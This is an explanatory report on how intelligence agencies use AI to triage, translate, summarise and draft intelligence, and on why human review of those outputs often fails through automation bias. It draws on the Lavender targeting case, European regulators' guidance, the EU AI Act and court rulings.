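# Oversight of AI use by intelligence agencies: human review and automation bias

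## Who oversees intelligence agencies, and where AI enters their work

Intelligence agencies gather information, much of it secretly, and turn it into reports for ministers, military commanders and other officials. The CIA recruits human sources abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, GCHQ in Britain and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) in Canada intercept communications. Many agencies now use artificial intelligence to sort, translate or summarise some of this material, or to draft reports, and several have assured the public that a person checks the results.

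*AI and expertise*, an article that a counterintelligence analyst wrote under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes all intelligence work as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings, so they rely on an intelligence service both to have a source in the room and to interpret what the source heard. AI adds another step of delegation, because the analyst who used to read the intercepts now hands part of the reading to a model.

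Human review happens inside the agency. An employee, the reviewer, checks a model output (a match, ranking, translation, summary or draft) before anyone uses it. An oversight body, which is outside the agency's chain of command, examines whether the agency acts lawfully and properly. It has to find out, often months later, whether reviewers catch errors such as wrong translations. Reviewers may miss them because people who work with automated systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it themselves.

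### The oversight bodies and their powers

Countries divide the job differently, but most arrangements draw on five kinds of institution.

| Kind of body | Access to classified material | When it acts | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Broad: records, staff and systems | During or after the activity | None directly; recommends and reports |
| Expert review agency | Broad, with narrow exceptions | After | None directly; recommends and reports |
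| Judicial commissioners | Warrant applications, plus inspections | Before and after | Can stop a warrant |
| Parliamentary committee | Classified briefings and papers, rarely the systems | Mostly after | Indirect, through law, money and publicity |
| Court | Classified evidence in the case file | Before, for surveillance orders; after, for complaints | Binding orders |

Inspectors general in the United States work closest to the agencies. The CIA's inspector general works inside the agency, has a statutory right of access to its records and employees, and reports to both the director and Congress. The director may halt an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) has a similar title but is outside the agencies. In its research paper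 *Global AI frameworks and regulation*, IGIS promised a later report on AI use by the country's own services.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency is an expert review agency whose full-time staff can demand almost any federal document, but not cabinet confidences. It cannot force an agency to accept its recommendations. In January 2026 it was examining how the country's security agencies use and govern AI, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026).

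In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the use of covert powers by more than 600 public authorities. Before one of the most intrusive powers, such as interception, can be used, a minister must approve a warrant, and then a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it too. IPCO's *What we do* calls this the "double-lock". IPCO's inspectors also visit the authorities afterwards and investigate cases of non-compliance, which may be human or technical errors.

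Parliamentary committees have less precise tools. In April 2026, Hansell (2026), the US under-secretary responsible for defence intelligence, testified to a House subcommittee about the next year's budget and the general posture of the defence intelligence services. Committees can also make a practice public. According to Spyscape's *Spy AI*, the British public first learned from a parliamentary committee's 2015 report that the agencies held bulk personal datasets, which are large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest.

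Courts can give intelligence agencies binding orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in Washington rules on surveillance applications in advance. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints afterwards and can quash a warrant, order the destruction of records or award compensation.

Oversight powers are divided awkwardly when it comes to human review. Judges and commissioners can say no, but they mostly do so about collection or after someone has complained. A warrant authorises an interception, but it does not usually settle which software will translate the result or how carefully a person will read the translation. Inspectors and review agencies could examine those matters because they have access to the systems and staff, but they can only make recommendations.

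### One message, from interception to finished report

Suppose an agency intercepts a voice message in which a shipping agent abroad tells a customer that a shipment of machine parts should leave port on Thursday, if the paperwork clears. The analyst who covers this trade does not speak the language.

The first stage is collection, in which officers choose which phone numbers, accounts or search terms to target, within the limits of the warrant. A model can suggest targets. ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026) reported that Israel Soong, the CIA's deputy chief AI officer, has talked of systems that would spot gaps in what the agency knows and propose ways to fill them. The officer who accepts or refuses the suggestion is the reviewer at this stage.

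The next step is triage, the automated sorting that decides which material a person will see. Software transcribes the speech, identifies the language and ranks the message against thousands of others. Soong's colleague Larry Taxson told the same audience that the aim is for an analyst to arrive in the morning and find the relevant intelligence already sifted and prioritised. Reviewers see only the top of the ranking, so if the model puts the shipping agent near the bottom, no one reviews the message. An agency could have someone sample the rejected material, but it lacks the staff. "We don't have enough humans to go through all this," said William Adkins of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

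Suppose the message survives and a model translates it, changing "should leave on Thursday" to "will leave on Thursday". A linguist who plays the recording can catch the error. The analyst, who has only the English text, can judge little more than whether the sentence makes sense, which it does. Both checks would appear as human review on an organisation chart.

Next, a model summarizes this message and forty others in one paragraph and omits the condition about paperwork. The reviewer could compare the paragraph with all forty-one translations, but the summary was meant to save that reading. The model may also invent details. The CIA's technology chief told Fortune (2024) that such systems are probabilistic, imprecise and prone to fabrication.

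In the analysis stage, the analyst compares the paragraph with satellite images, reports from human sources and past shipments, and works out what it means. A model may flag a trend, test a conclusion or draft the key judgements, the short statements at the head of an assessment. It may also play the role of a foreign leader, as in the CIA tool that Nover describes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders*, which lets analysts converse with simulated presidents and prime ministers. The analyst now both reviews the model's text and writes the report, so it is hard to tell afterwards whose judgement a given sentence expresses.

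Finally, editors and managers check the draft against the agency's tradecraft standards, which cover sourcing, stating uncertainty and weighing alternative explanations. A manager then approves it for distribution. The CIA plans to use AI for part of this check too, so a model could help write a draft and then help check it. Several model outputs separate the manager from the recording. A sentence stating that the supplier has confirmed a Thursday departure would look well sourced, and its source reference would be genuine.

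### What agencies have confirmed

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the agency's fullest recent account of its use of AI in a speech on 9 April 2026 at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency plans to add AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and identify trends for analysts to examine. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that this is due within two years. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents,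 programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico article, reports that the CIA is testing 300 AI projects in areas such as data processing and translation. Analysts may never use some of these projects, so the figure is a better measure of the agency's interest in AI than of its use.

Less is clear about the AI-generated report. The Decoder calls it fully autonomous and Semafor says it was written with no human involvement, but SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's write-up, calls it "AI-assisted". These are very different claims about human review, though all three describe the same remark in one speech. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, credits the report to the Directorate of Operations, which runs human sources.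 If so, the report may have been a write-up of raw information rather than a finished assessment, but none of the other accounts mentions the directorate. They also don't give the report's subject or say whether it was sent out, or who read it beforehand. The CIA has confirmed that AI generated a report, but the claim that nobody checked it is an inference from an adjective used to describe it.

CIA officials have said little about how people will check AI output in general. Ellis said that people would stay in the process. In January, ClearanceJobs drew from Soong and Taxson the principle of keeping a human in the loop "at the most critical nodes". This is narrower than reviewing every output, and it leaves open who decides which nodes are critical. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) told technology companies in June that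 "only people can decide which path to follow" and that the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went. His remarks do not explain how officers check what a model gives them. Insurance Journal (2026) noted that President Trump's memo on AI for the security agencies, issued shortly before the speech, did not directly specify how much human involvement they need.

The NSA has been somewhat firmer about human review. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that what the models produce "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" (Bennet, 2026, *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access*). He was describing a check for compliance with the law, which an inaccurate translation could still pass. He did not identify the models in use. In September the agency's cybersecurity chief promised that work that takes days or weeks would go "much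 faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Triple-checking is compatible with that speed only if the checks are quick or cover a small part of what the models process.

The ACLU of Florida, part of the American civil liberties organisation, says the NSA also uses AI to gather information on foreign governments, help with language processing, search networks for threats and monitor its own analysts as they work. "Unfortunately, that's about all we know," it adds. The monitoring of analysts deserves more attention, because it may already give the agency data on how long they spend on a model output before accepting it.

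The Canadian Security Intelligence Service told The Canadian Press, in an article carried by CFJC Today, that early in 2026 it would begin a pilot of AI for transcribing audio, translating material and examining documents. It also planned to test a chatbot-style tool for writing, editing and summarising. Its spokesman said the outputs are always subject to human review for accuracy and appropriateness, though "subject to" could mean either that someone reads every output or only that someone may. The CSE uses machine learning to detect threats in network data and classify malicious software. The RCMP, the federal police, have used face-matching software on images and video from investigations.

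In Britain, outsiders have to infer more about how intelligence agencies use AI. The heads of the CIA and MI6 said in 2024 that their agencies use it to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large volumes of data. For other uses, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the campaign group Privacy International, relies on leaked documents and on "reading between the lines of cryptic procurement requests". The group's longer accompanying report lists translation, sentiment analysis and profiling as likely uses, and says it drew on other countries' practice and on what the tools can do. These are reasonable grounds for guessing how the agencies use AI, but they are not evidence about reviewers, since neither a contract for translation software nor the software's capabilities can show who reads the translations.

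### What reaches the outsider

Outside bodies that judge an agency's work usually begin with its finished reports, from which they can learn a good deal. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, had reviewed hundreds of reports from the past decade and judged that these 19 fell short of standards for tradecraft and political independence. The findings of an internal review were the same. In this kind of review, the reviewers assess what is on the page, such as the sourcing, reasoning and tone.

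A finished report does not show how carefully someone checked a model's output. If the translation in the shipping report had been correct, a linguist might have played the recording twice to confirm it, or an analyst with sixty items in the queue might have glanced at the English and clicked "approve". The report would have the same wording, source reference and manager's approval in either case, so an inspector who had only the report could not tell which had happened.

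## What makes human review genuine

Human review is genuine when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to reject an output, and their judgement can change what happens. A check that lacks just one of these conditions can still let an error through. A linguist who replays the shipping agent's recording has carried out a genuine review, but an analyst who only glances at the English translation before clicking "approve" has not.

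### How a check can fail

An agency could require a linguist to approve the earlier translation, in which "should leave on Thursday" became "will leave on Thursday", before the analyst sees it.

A human reviewer needs access to the underlying evidence. A linguist whose clearance does not cover a recording cannot check whether an AI translation of it is accurate, even if she is fluent, has enough time and is free to reject it. She can only confirm that the translation is good English. Intelligence agencies are especially prone to this failure because they restrict raw material to people with a specific need for it.

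An analyst who could catch an error in any one recording can't catch the errors in all of them if she has two hundred to finish by noon. Something similar happened in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared the income welfare recipients had declared with their tax records and sent debt notices where the figures differed. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recounts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices. But managers wanted volume, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

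A reviewer who doesn't speak the source language lacks the skill to check a machine translation, however much time she has. Other gaps in skill are harder to spot. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), notes in *Meaningful Human Intervention* that judging an algorithm's output can be harder than making the decision unaided, and can take different skills. For example, an excellent translator may not know that a particular model tends to turn "should" into "will".

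A reviewer can be unable to correct an error for a reason as trivial as missing instructions. In one of the Dutch authority's invented examples, a monitoring algorithm emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change the record. Fear of a penalty may also stop reviewers from overriding a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override it but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told some of them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The advisers were also overworked and poorly trained, as the EDPS notes, so fear was not the only cause.

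Suppose the linguist has everything described so far, but reads the English translation first, then plays the recording to hear whether it fits, and finds that it more or less does. She has looked for confirmation of the model's judgement without forming her own. This failure is hard to see from outside. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to it, but if the system was right about 95% of the time, careful officers working alone would have agreed with it about as often.

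Finally, a reviewer must be able to change the outcome. The linguist may hear "should" and correct the translation, but then learn that the report went out an hour ago. Or her correction may go into a comments field that isn't passed to the summarising model. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group with no power to change grades or how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

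### How two regulators turn the conditions into questions

Both European regulators wrote for organisations that make decisions about individuals, such as those on loans and benefits, not for intelligence agencies. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. An organisation escapes that restriction if a person intervenes meaningfully, so it has a motive to count any click as an intervention. European guidelines quoted by the Dutch authority forbid organisations to get round the law by "fabricating human involvement". An intelligence agency that wants to reassure the public has a similar motive to exaggerate human involvement.

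The Dutch authority published its consultation text in March 2025 and announced the final guidance that July, in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The consultation text consists largely of questions for organisations to ask themselves. An inspector could ask an intelligence agency many of them almost unchanged.

| Condition | Questions adapted from the Dutch consultation text |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Can reviewers see the data that the algorithm used? Can they get more? |
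| Time | How many outputs does a reviewer assess each day? Is there a daily minimum? |
| Skill | Could reviewers make the decision without the algorithm? Do they know how often it is wrong? |
| Authority | How often do reviewers go against the algorithm, and what happens to them when they do? |
| Own judgement | Do reviewers assess parts of the decision in their own way? Do they often decide cases without the algorithm? |
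| Effect | Does the algorithm deliver a complete outcome or information for part of a decision? Can reviewers correct it? |

Some of these questions can be answered from a log, such as how many outputs there are per day. Others require interviews, where reviewers who are afraid to go against the algorithm may also be afraid to admit it. The authority sets no minimum time for a review, because the right amount depends on the decision. It also warns against treating its list as a checklist, and says that a tidy review process can distract from a decision that is itself unethical.

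The EDPS uses a shorter list from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they must want to prevent harm. An analyst who has spent a year trying to prove that a supplier ships missile parts may welcome a translation that uses "will". An outsider can't inspect her motives but can find out what her managers count and reward. The EDPS argues that targets in Robodebt gave staff the wrong intentions as well as too little time.

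The Dutch authority has since applied its ideas to the Dutch tax service. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter to the service, it wrote that human intervention is meaningful if an assessment by a person, rather than by the computer, determines the consequences. The tax service had more than 100 tools for selecting cases that needed extra attention. It reported human intervention for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and for a few it did not know. The authority told the service to assess, and if necessary investigate, whether the intervention was meaningful, rather than accepting the reported figure as evidence that it was. An oversight body could ask the same of an agency that says its outputs are "subject to human review".

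### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Officials often promise a "human in the loop". Strictly, this means the process stops until a person approves the output. With a human on the loop, the process continues unless the person watching it steps in. With humans out of the loop, nobody can step in before the output takes effect. Some press accounts described the CIA's AI-generated report this way.

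These phrases describe a person's place in a process, not what the person does there. Someone who presses an "approve" button without reading is still in the loop. A signature on a report is evidence that someone gave permission, and perhaps accepted responsibility, but not that anyone looked for errors. The EDPS adopts the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people formally decide but largely follow the system. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding alone and to design their safeguards accordingly.

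Supervising software from on the loop is a different job from reviewing its output. A supervisor watching a dashboard of ten thousand translations an hour can notice that the software has stopped, or that everything in one language is coming out as nonsense, but not that a single "will" has been mistranslated. Even the simpler job of watching for emergencies is hard to keep up. When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Crash investigators blamed her distraction, but they also found that Uber's system did too little to keep her attentive.

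The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is doing the job well. The operator cannot verify each step in real time, so she can judge only whether the results look acceptable, as the "will" translation does.

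A later audit can have the strengths that supervision lacks. An auditor who compares two hundred of last month's translations with the recordings may have the evidence, time, skill and independence that the original reviewer did not. But she cannot affect reports that have already gone out. The EDPS likewise objects that when outputs are sampled after the fact, the harm may already have happened and errors in the unsampled cases may never come to light. An audit can estimate how often the model and its reviewers fail together, which no single reviewer can do, but it does not check the translations outside the sample.

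### Two awkward cases

Suppose a model ranks forty messages above ten thousand others and passes the forty to an analyst. She has the recordings, knows the languages and has the morning to work through them, and she rejects three as irrelevant. She has genuinely reviewed those forty, but the model also ranked the other ten thousand, and no one has checked whether a shipping agent's message belongs at number 6,000. The agency could truthfully say that a person reviews everything it reports, even though no one reviews the messages it discards.

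She may also misjudge the forty messages, because the model put them in front of her and she starts out believing that they matter. The Dutch authority suggests mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't take the selection on trust. Someone would then also see a few of the discarded messages.

A reviewer who checks a model's summary against a second model's summary may learn little from their agreement. Suppose each model leaves out a particular condition in the source one time in ten. If their failures are independent, both leave it out one time in a hundred, and their agreement is fairly good evidence that the summary is complete. If they fail on exactly the same passages, both leave it out one time in ten, and the comparison adds nothing. Models trained on much the same text may well be closer to the second case, and the reviewer usually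 cannot tell.

Even fully independent models would not expose the mistranslation, because both summarise the same English text, which doesn't show that the agent said "should". Comparing the summaries still helps the reviewer decide where to look. If they disagree and she opens the translations to find out why, she has begun a genuine review. If they agree and she approves without opening the translations, she has relied on two model outputs instead of one.

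### Lavender

The best-known account of intelligence officers approving model outputs comes from the Gaza war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers directly involved with AI targeting, whom he identified only by initials or not at all. They described a program, also called Lavender, that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked some 37,000 people as potential targets, whom the air force could bomb in their homes.

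About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then approved its sweeping use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence about an alleged junior militant. A senior officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each name, confirming that the target was a man, which could be done by listening to a voice. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate check covered how many civilians the strike was likely to kill.

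At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours, or about five working weeks. The main defect, more than the short time, was that the officers by their own account checked the target's sex and left membership of Hamas to the model. Twenty seconds is probably enough to tell whether a voice is male, and the check could catch a woman whom the model had marked by mistake. But it would miss a man whose father or brother had given him a militant's phone, which B. described as a common error.

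The sample tested the model's overall accuracy and did not review each output, so the army knew that roughly one selection in ten was wrong but not which one. The 90% accuracy rate also might not hold once the army changed the settings. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers under pressure from above attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers.

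The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 that its AI tools only assist officers and that an analyst must examine each target independently. It told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the reported system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack.

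The two accounts contradict each other about the software, and some evidence from inside the military counts against the denial. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli signals intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The speaker also stressed that people make the final decisions. The accounts contradict each other less directly about human review, because the military cites its directives while the officers describe their practice, and a 20-second review could breach those directives. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes them as "at least partially consonant".

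B.'s testimony deserves some weight because B. was defending the system. B. said "It has proven itself" and added that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. Both were defending a decision to skip review, so they had little reason to understate how much review there was.

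Later evidence has not settled the matter. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also reported a 20-second decision review, but for "time constrained" targets, which may be a different procedure from the one B. described. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding concerns the tools, not the people checking them. Abraham repeated in a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that the check of a target's sex was the only supervision of Lavender's selections for many months, but he was restating his own reporting. Practice may also have varied between tools. Another system, the Gospel, finds tunnels, rockets and other sites. According to the NZ Herald, analysts vetted its recommendations before a senior officer added them to the target list.

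The dispute has recently become more legal than factual. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a September 2026 interview, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Neither argument can establish how long officers spent on each name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

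### The usual assurance, taken apart

Agencies' public statements about human review tend to rely on an argument like this:

1. A person approves every output.
2. A person who approves an output can detect errors in it.
3. So people catch the errors.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because someone who can detect an error, like the linguist with two hundred recordings, may not look for it.

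Usually nobody approves the rankings that AI produces at triage, so the first premise, that a person approves every output, does not hold there. CIA officials have promised human involvement only at "the most critical nodes".

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green disputed the second premise. Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. Because the policies assume that people can, Green added, governments adopt faulty or contentious algorithms with a false sense of security.

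IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is one example of how the prospect of human review can make a weak product look safe enough to use. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed doctors would catch any errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it confidently.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say. An intelligence agency could hardly publish all of that evidence and reasoning, but an oversight body with access to classified material could examine it on the public's behalf. This would be weaker than the open scrutiny Green had in mind.

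When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it may take the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to take over. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

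The linguist could end up in the same position. If a navy boards the wrong ship because of the translation, the file will contain her approval but probably not the decision to give her two hundred recordings in a morning. The EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage, not just why the person missed one.

One good argument for human review is that approval assigns responsibility. A linguist who has to sign a translation has a reason to listen to the recording, and an inspector has someone to question. Without a named reviewer, the model's developer, the manager and the analyst can each blame the others. Elish shows that blame often goes to the wrong person, but not that nobody should be responsible. An agency could also hold the manager who sets the workload responsible. The difficulty is holding reviewers responsible without frightening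 them into agreeing with the system, as happened in Poland. To balance these aims, the Dutch authority says organisations should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but should still be able to assess the quality of their work and act on wrong decisions.

The other reply is that imperfect review still catches some errors. A fraud-detection algorithm may flag an enormous sum that a person recognises as a misplaced comma. Suppose a model translates 1,000 messages and gets 100 wrong, and reviewers catch 40 of the errors without spoiling any correct translations. Sixty wrong translations then go forward instead of 100.

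Green's objection applies if the agency would have used the model less without the reviewers. If managers translate 3,000 messages instead of 1,000 because they expect people to review the output, the same rates produce 300 errors, of which reviewers catch 120 and 180 reach analysts. Without review, the smaller batch would have sent analysts only 100 errors, though the agency also gets three times as many messages to read. So the value of review depends partly on whether the agency would have used the model anyway. An oversight body can look for evidence of this in the system's approval records. If managers accepted a 10% error rate because people would check the output, someone should have measured how many of the errors those people catch.

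## What laws and policies require of human review

The law mostly does not require intelligence agencies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, but it does not apply to national security. Britain restricts decisions made solely by machines, but exempts its intelligence services where national security requires it. In the United States, a 2024 presidential framework set fairly detailed duties, but President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. Some of the strictest rules on human review come from a court case about airline passengers.

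### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many that police forces, border guards and benefits offices use to assess people. Its rules on human review, which it calls "human oversight", are in Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text, places the main duty on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, and must enable them to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

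They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. The article specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which would include systems that translate text or rank messages.

These duties match several of the conditions of genuine review, but Article 14 does not mention time. A linguist who knows a translation model's weaknesses, understands automation bias and can reject the output may still have two hundred recordings to finish by noon. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could read "support" as including time, though the Act does not say so.

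The duty on automation bias is also rather weak, because reviewers can be aware of the bias and still not resist it. A provider that explains automation bias in its manual could plausibly claim to have complied, even if reviewers keep accepting wrong outputs as often as before. A regulator could reply that the system must be open to *effective* oversight, and that catching only a small share of wrong outputs is evidence that it isn't. But the Act does not require anyone to measure that share.

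Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the uses closest to intelligence work, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

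These rules do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and gave providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older ones comply. It also softened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to help staff learn about it. National regulators will enforce Article 14 and can fine companies, while each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

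Article 2 of the EU AI Act largely exempts intelligence agencies from the Act's human oversight requirements. The text, as reproduced in *Article 2* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of the type of organisation doing the work, so it also covers contractors. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes, which makes the exemption sound narrower than it is. Under the Act's own wording, an agency can buy an ordinary commercial translation model, use it only for national security, and have no obligations under Article 14 for that use.

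The word "exclusively" limits the national security exception. If an agency shares a high-risk system with a police force that uses it for criminal investigations, the Act applies to the police use. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, points out that a supplier serving both intelligence agencies and police may have to develop two versions of a system, and that the agencies increasingly work with the police.

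Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exemption may be wider than EU law allows. In a 2020 case, *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU Court of Justice held that national security exempts states from EU law only when they act entirely by themselves. If they make a phone company keep or hand over data, EU law applies. The AI Act's exemption covers both situations, so the Court could one day narrow it. Until somebody brings a case, an oversight body can't use this argument to hold an agency to Article 14. It would do better to look at the data protection law that applies to the source of the agency's data, since the Court has already applied that law to security measures involving private companies.

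### The passenger-data judgment

That body of law produced the Court's most detailed account of what a human reviewer must do. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking details, known as passenger name records, to a special unit in each country. The unit's software compares the records with police databases and with risk criteria, such as a travel pattern typical of drug couriers. The directive already required a person to check every match individually, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes. It gave little indication of what the check should involve.

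A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's constitutional court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it as permitting only what was strictly necessary to fight terrorism and serious crime.

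The Court's reasoning on human review started from the error rate. The system screened huge numbers of passengers whom nobody suspected of anything, and in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found that at least five out of six of the people it flagged were false matches. The individual check was therefore a large part of what made the screening tolerable, so the Court specified what the check had to involve.

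(Those figures are also mildly good news about the reviewers. People who reject five matches in six are not simply approving whatever the software gives them. The figures do not reveal how many of the remaining matches were wrong too.)

The Court required each country to give its reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match really points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminated. The unit must document the review so that others can verify that it was lawful. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities that receive the result must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. They may not rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that harms a passenger.

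The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention, because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria. Such a system may be so opaque that nobody can tell why it flagged a particular passenger, which would leave little point in an individual review and make the result hard to challenge in court. Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, a statement by a member of the European Parliament, presented this as a ban on "black box" machine learning for risk scores. The judgment's wording is a little narrower and covers systems that rewrite their own criteria. A model that engineers train once and then freeze might fall outside that wording, though the Court's concern about opacity would apply to it equally.

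Opacity matters more when a reviewer can't check an output against its source. A linguist doesn't need to know why a model wrote "will" in the shipping message, because she can play the recording and hear "should". When software scores a passenger as a likely courier, the reviewer has no comparable source to check, so unless he can see which criteria produced the score, he can judge only the score itself. For each of an intelligence agency's tools, an oversight body could find out whether the reviewer can check the output against evidence, or can at least see the reasons for it.

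The judgment binds EU countries when they handle passenger data under the directive. National courts and data protection authorities can enforce it, and the European Commission can take a government to court. It doesn't regulate how an intelligence service reviews its own intercepts, but it does limit the services' use of passenger data. The Belgian law had also let the authorities process this data to monitor matters within the remit of the intelligence and security services, and the Court held that the directive allows only the purposes it lists. A service therefore cannot use the passenger database as a general source of intelligence, even if its staff check the matches carefully.

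### Britain's rules on automated decisions

Part 4 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 sets separate rules for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Section 96 forbids them to make a decision that significantly affects someone based solely on automated processing of that person's data. The ban does not apply if the law requires or authorises the decision, the person has consented, or the decision concerns a contract with them.

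When an agency relies on legal authority to make an automated decision, section 97 requires it to notify the person as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then has a month to ask the agency to reconsider, or to take a new decision that is not solely automated. Section 98 separately entitles people to know, on request, the reasoning behind processing whose results the agency has applied to them.

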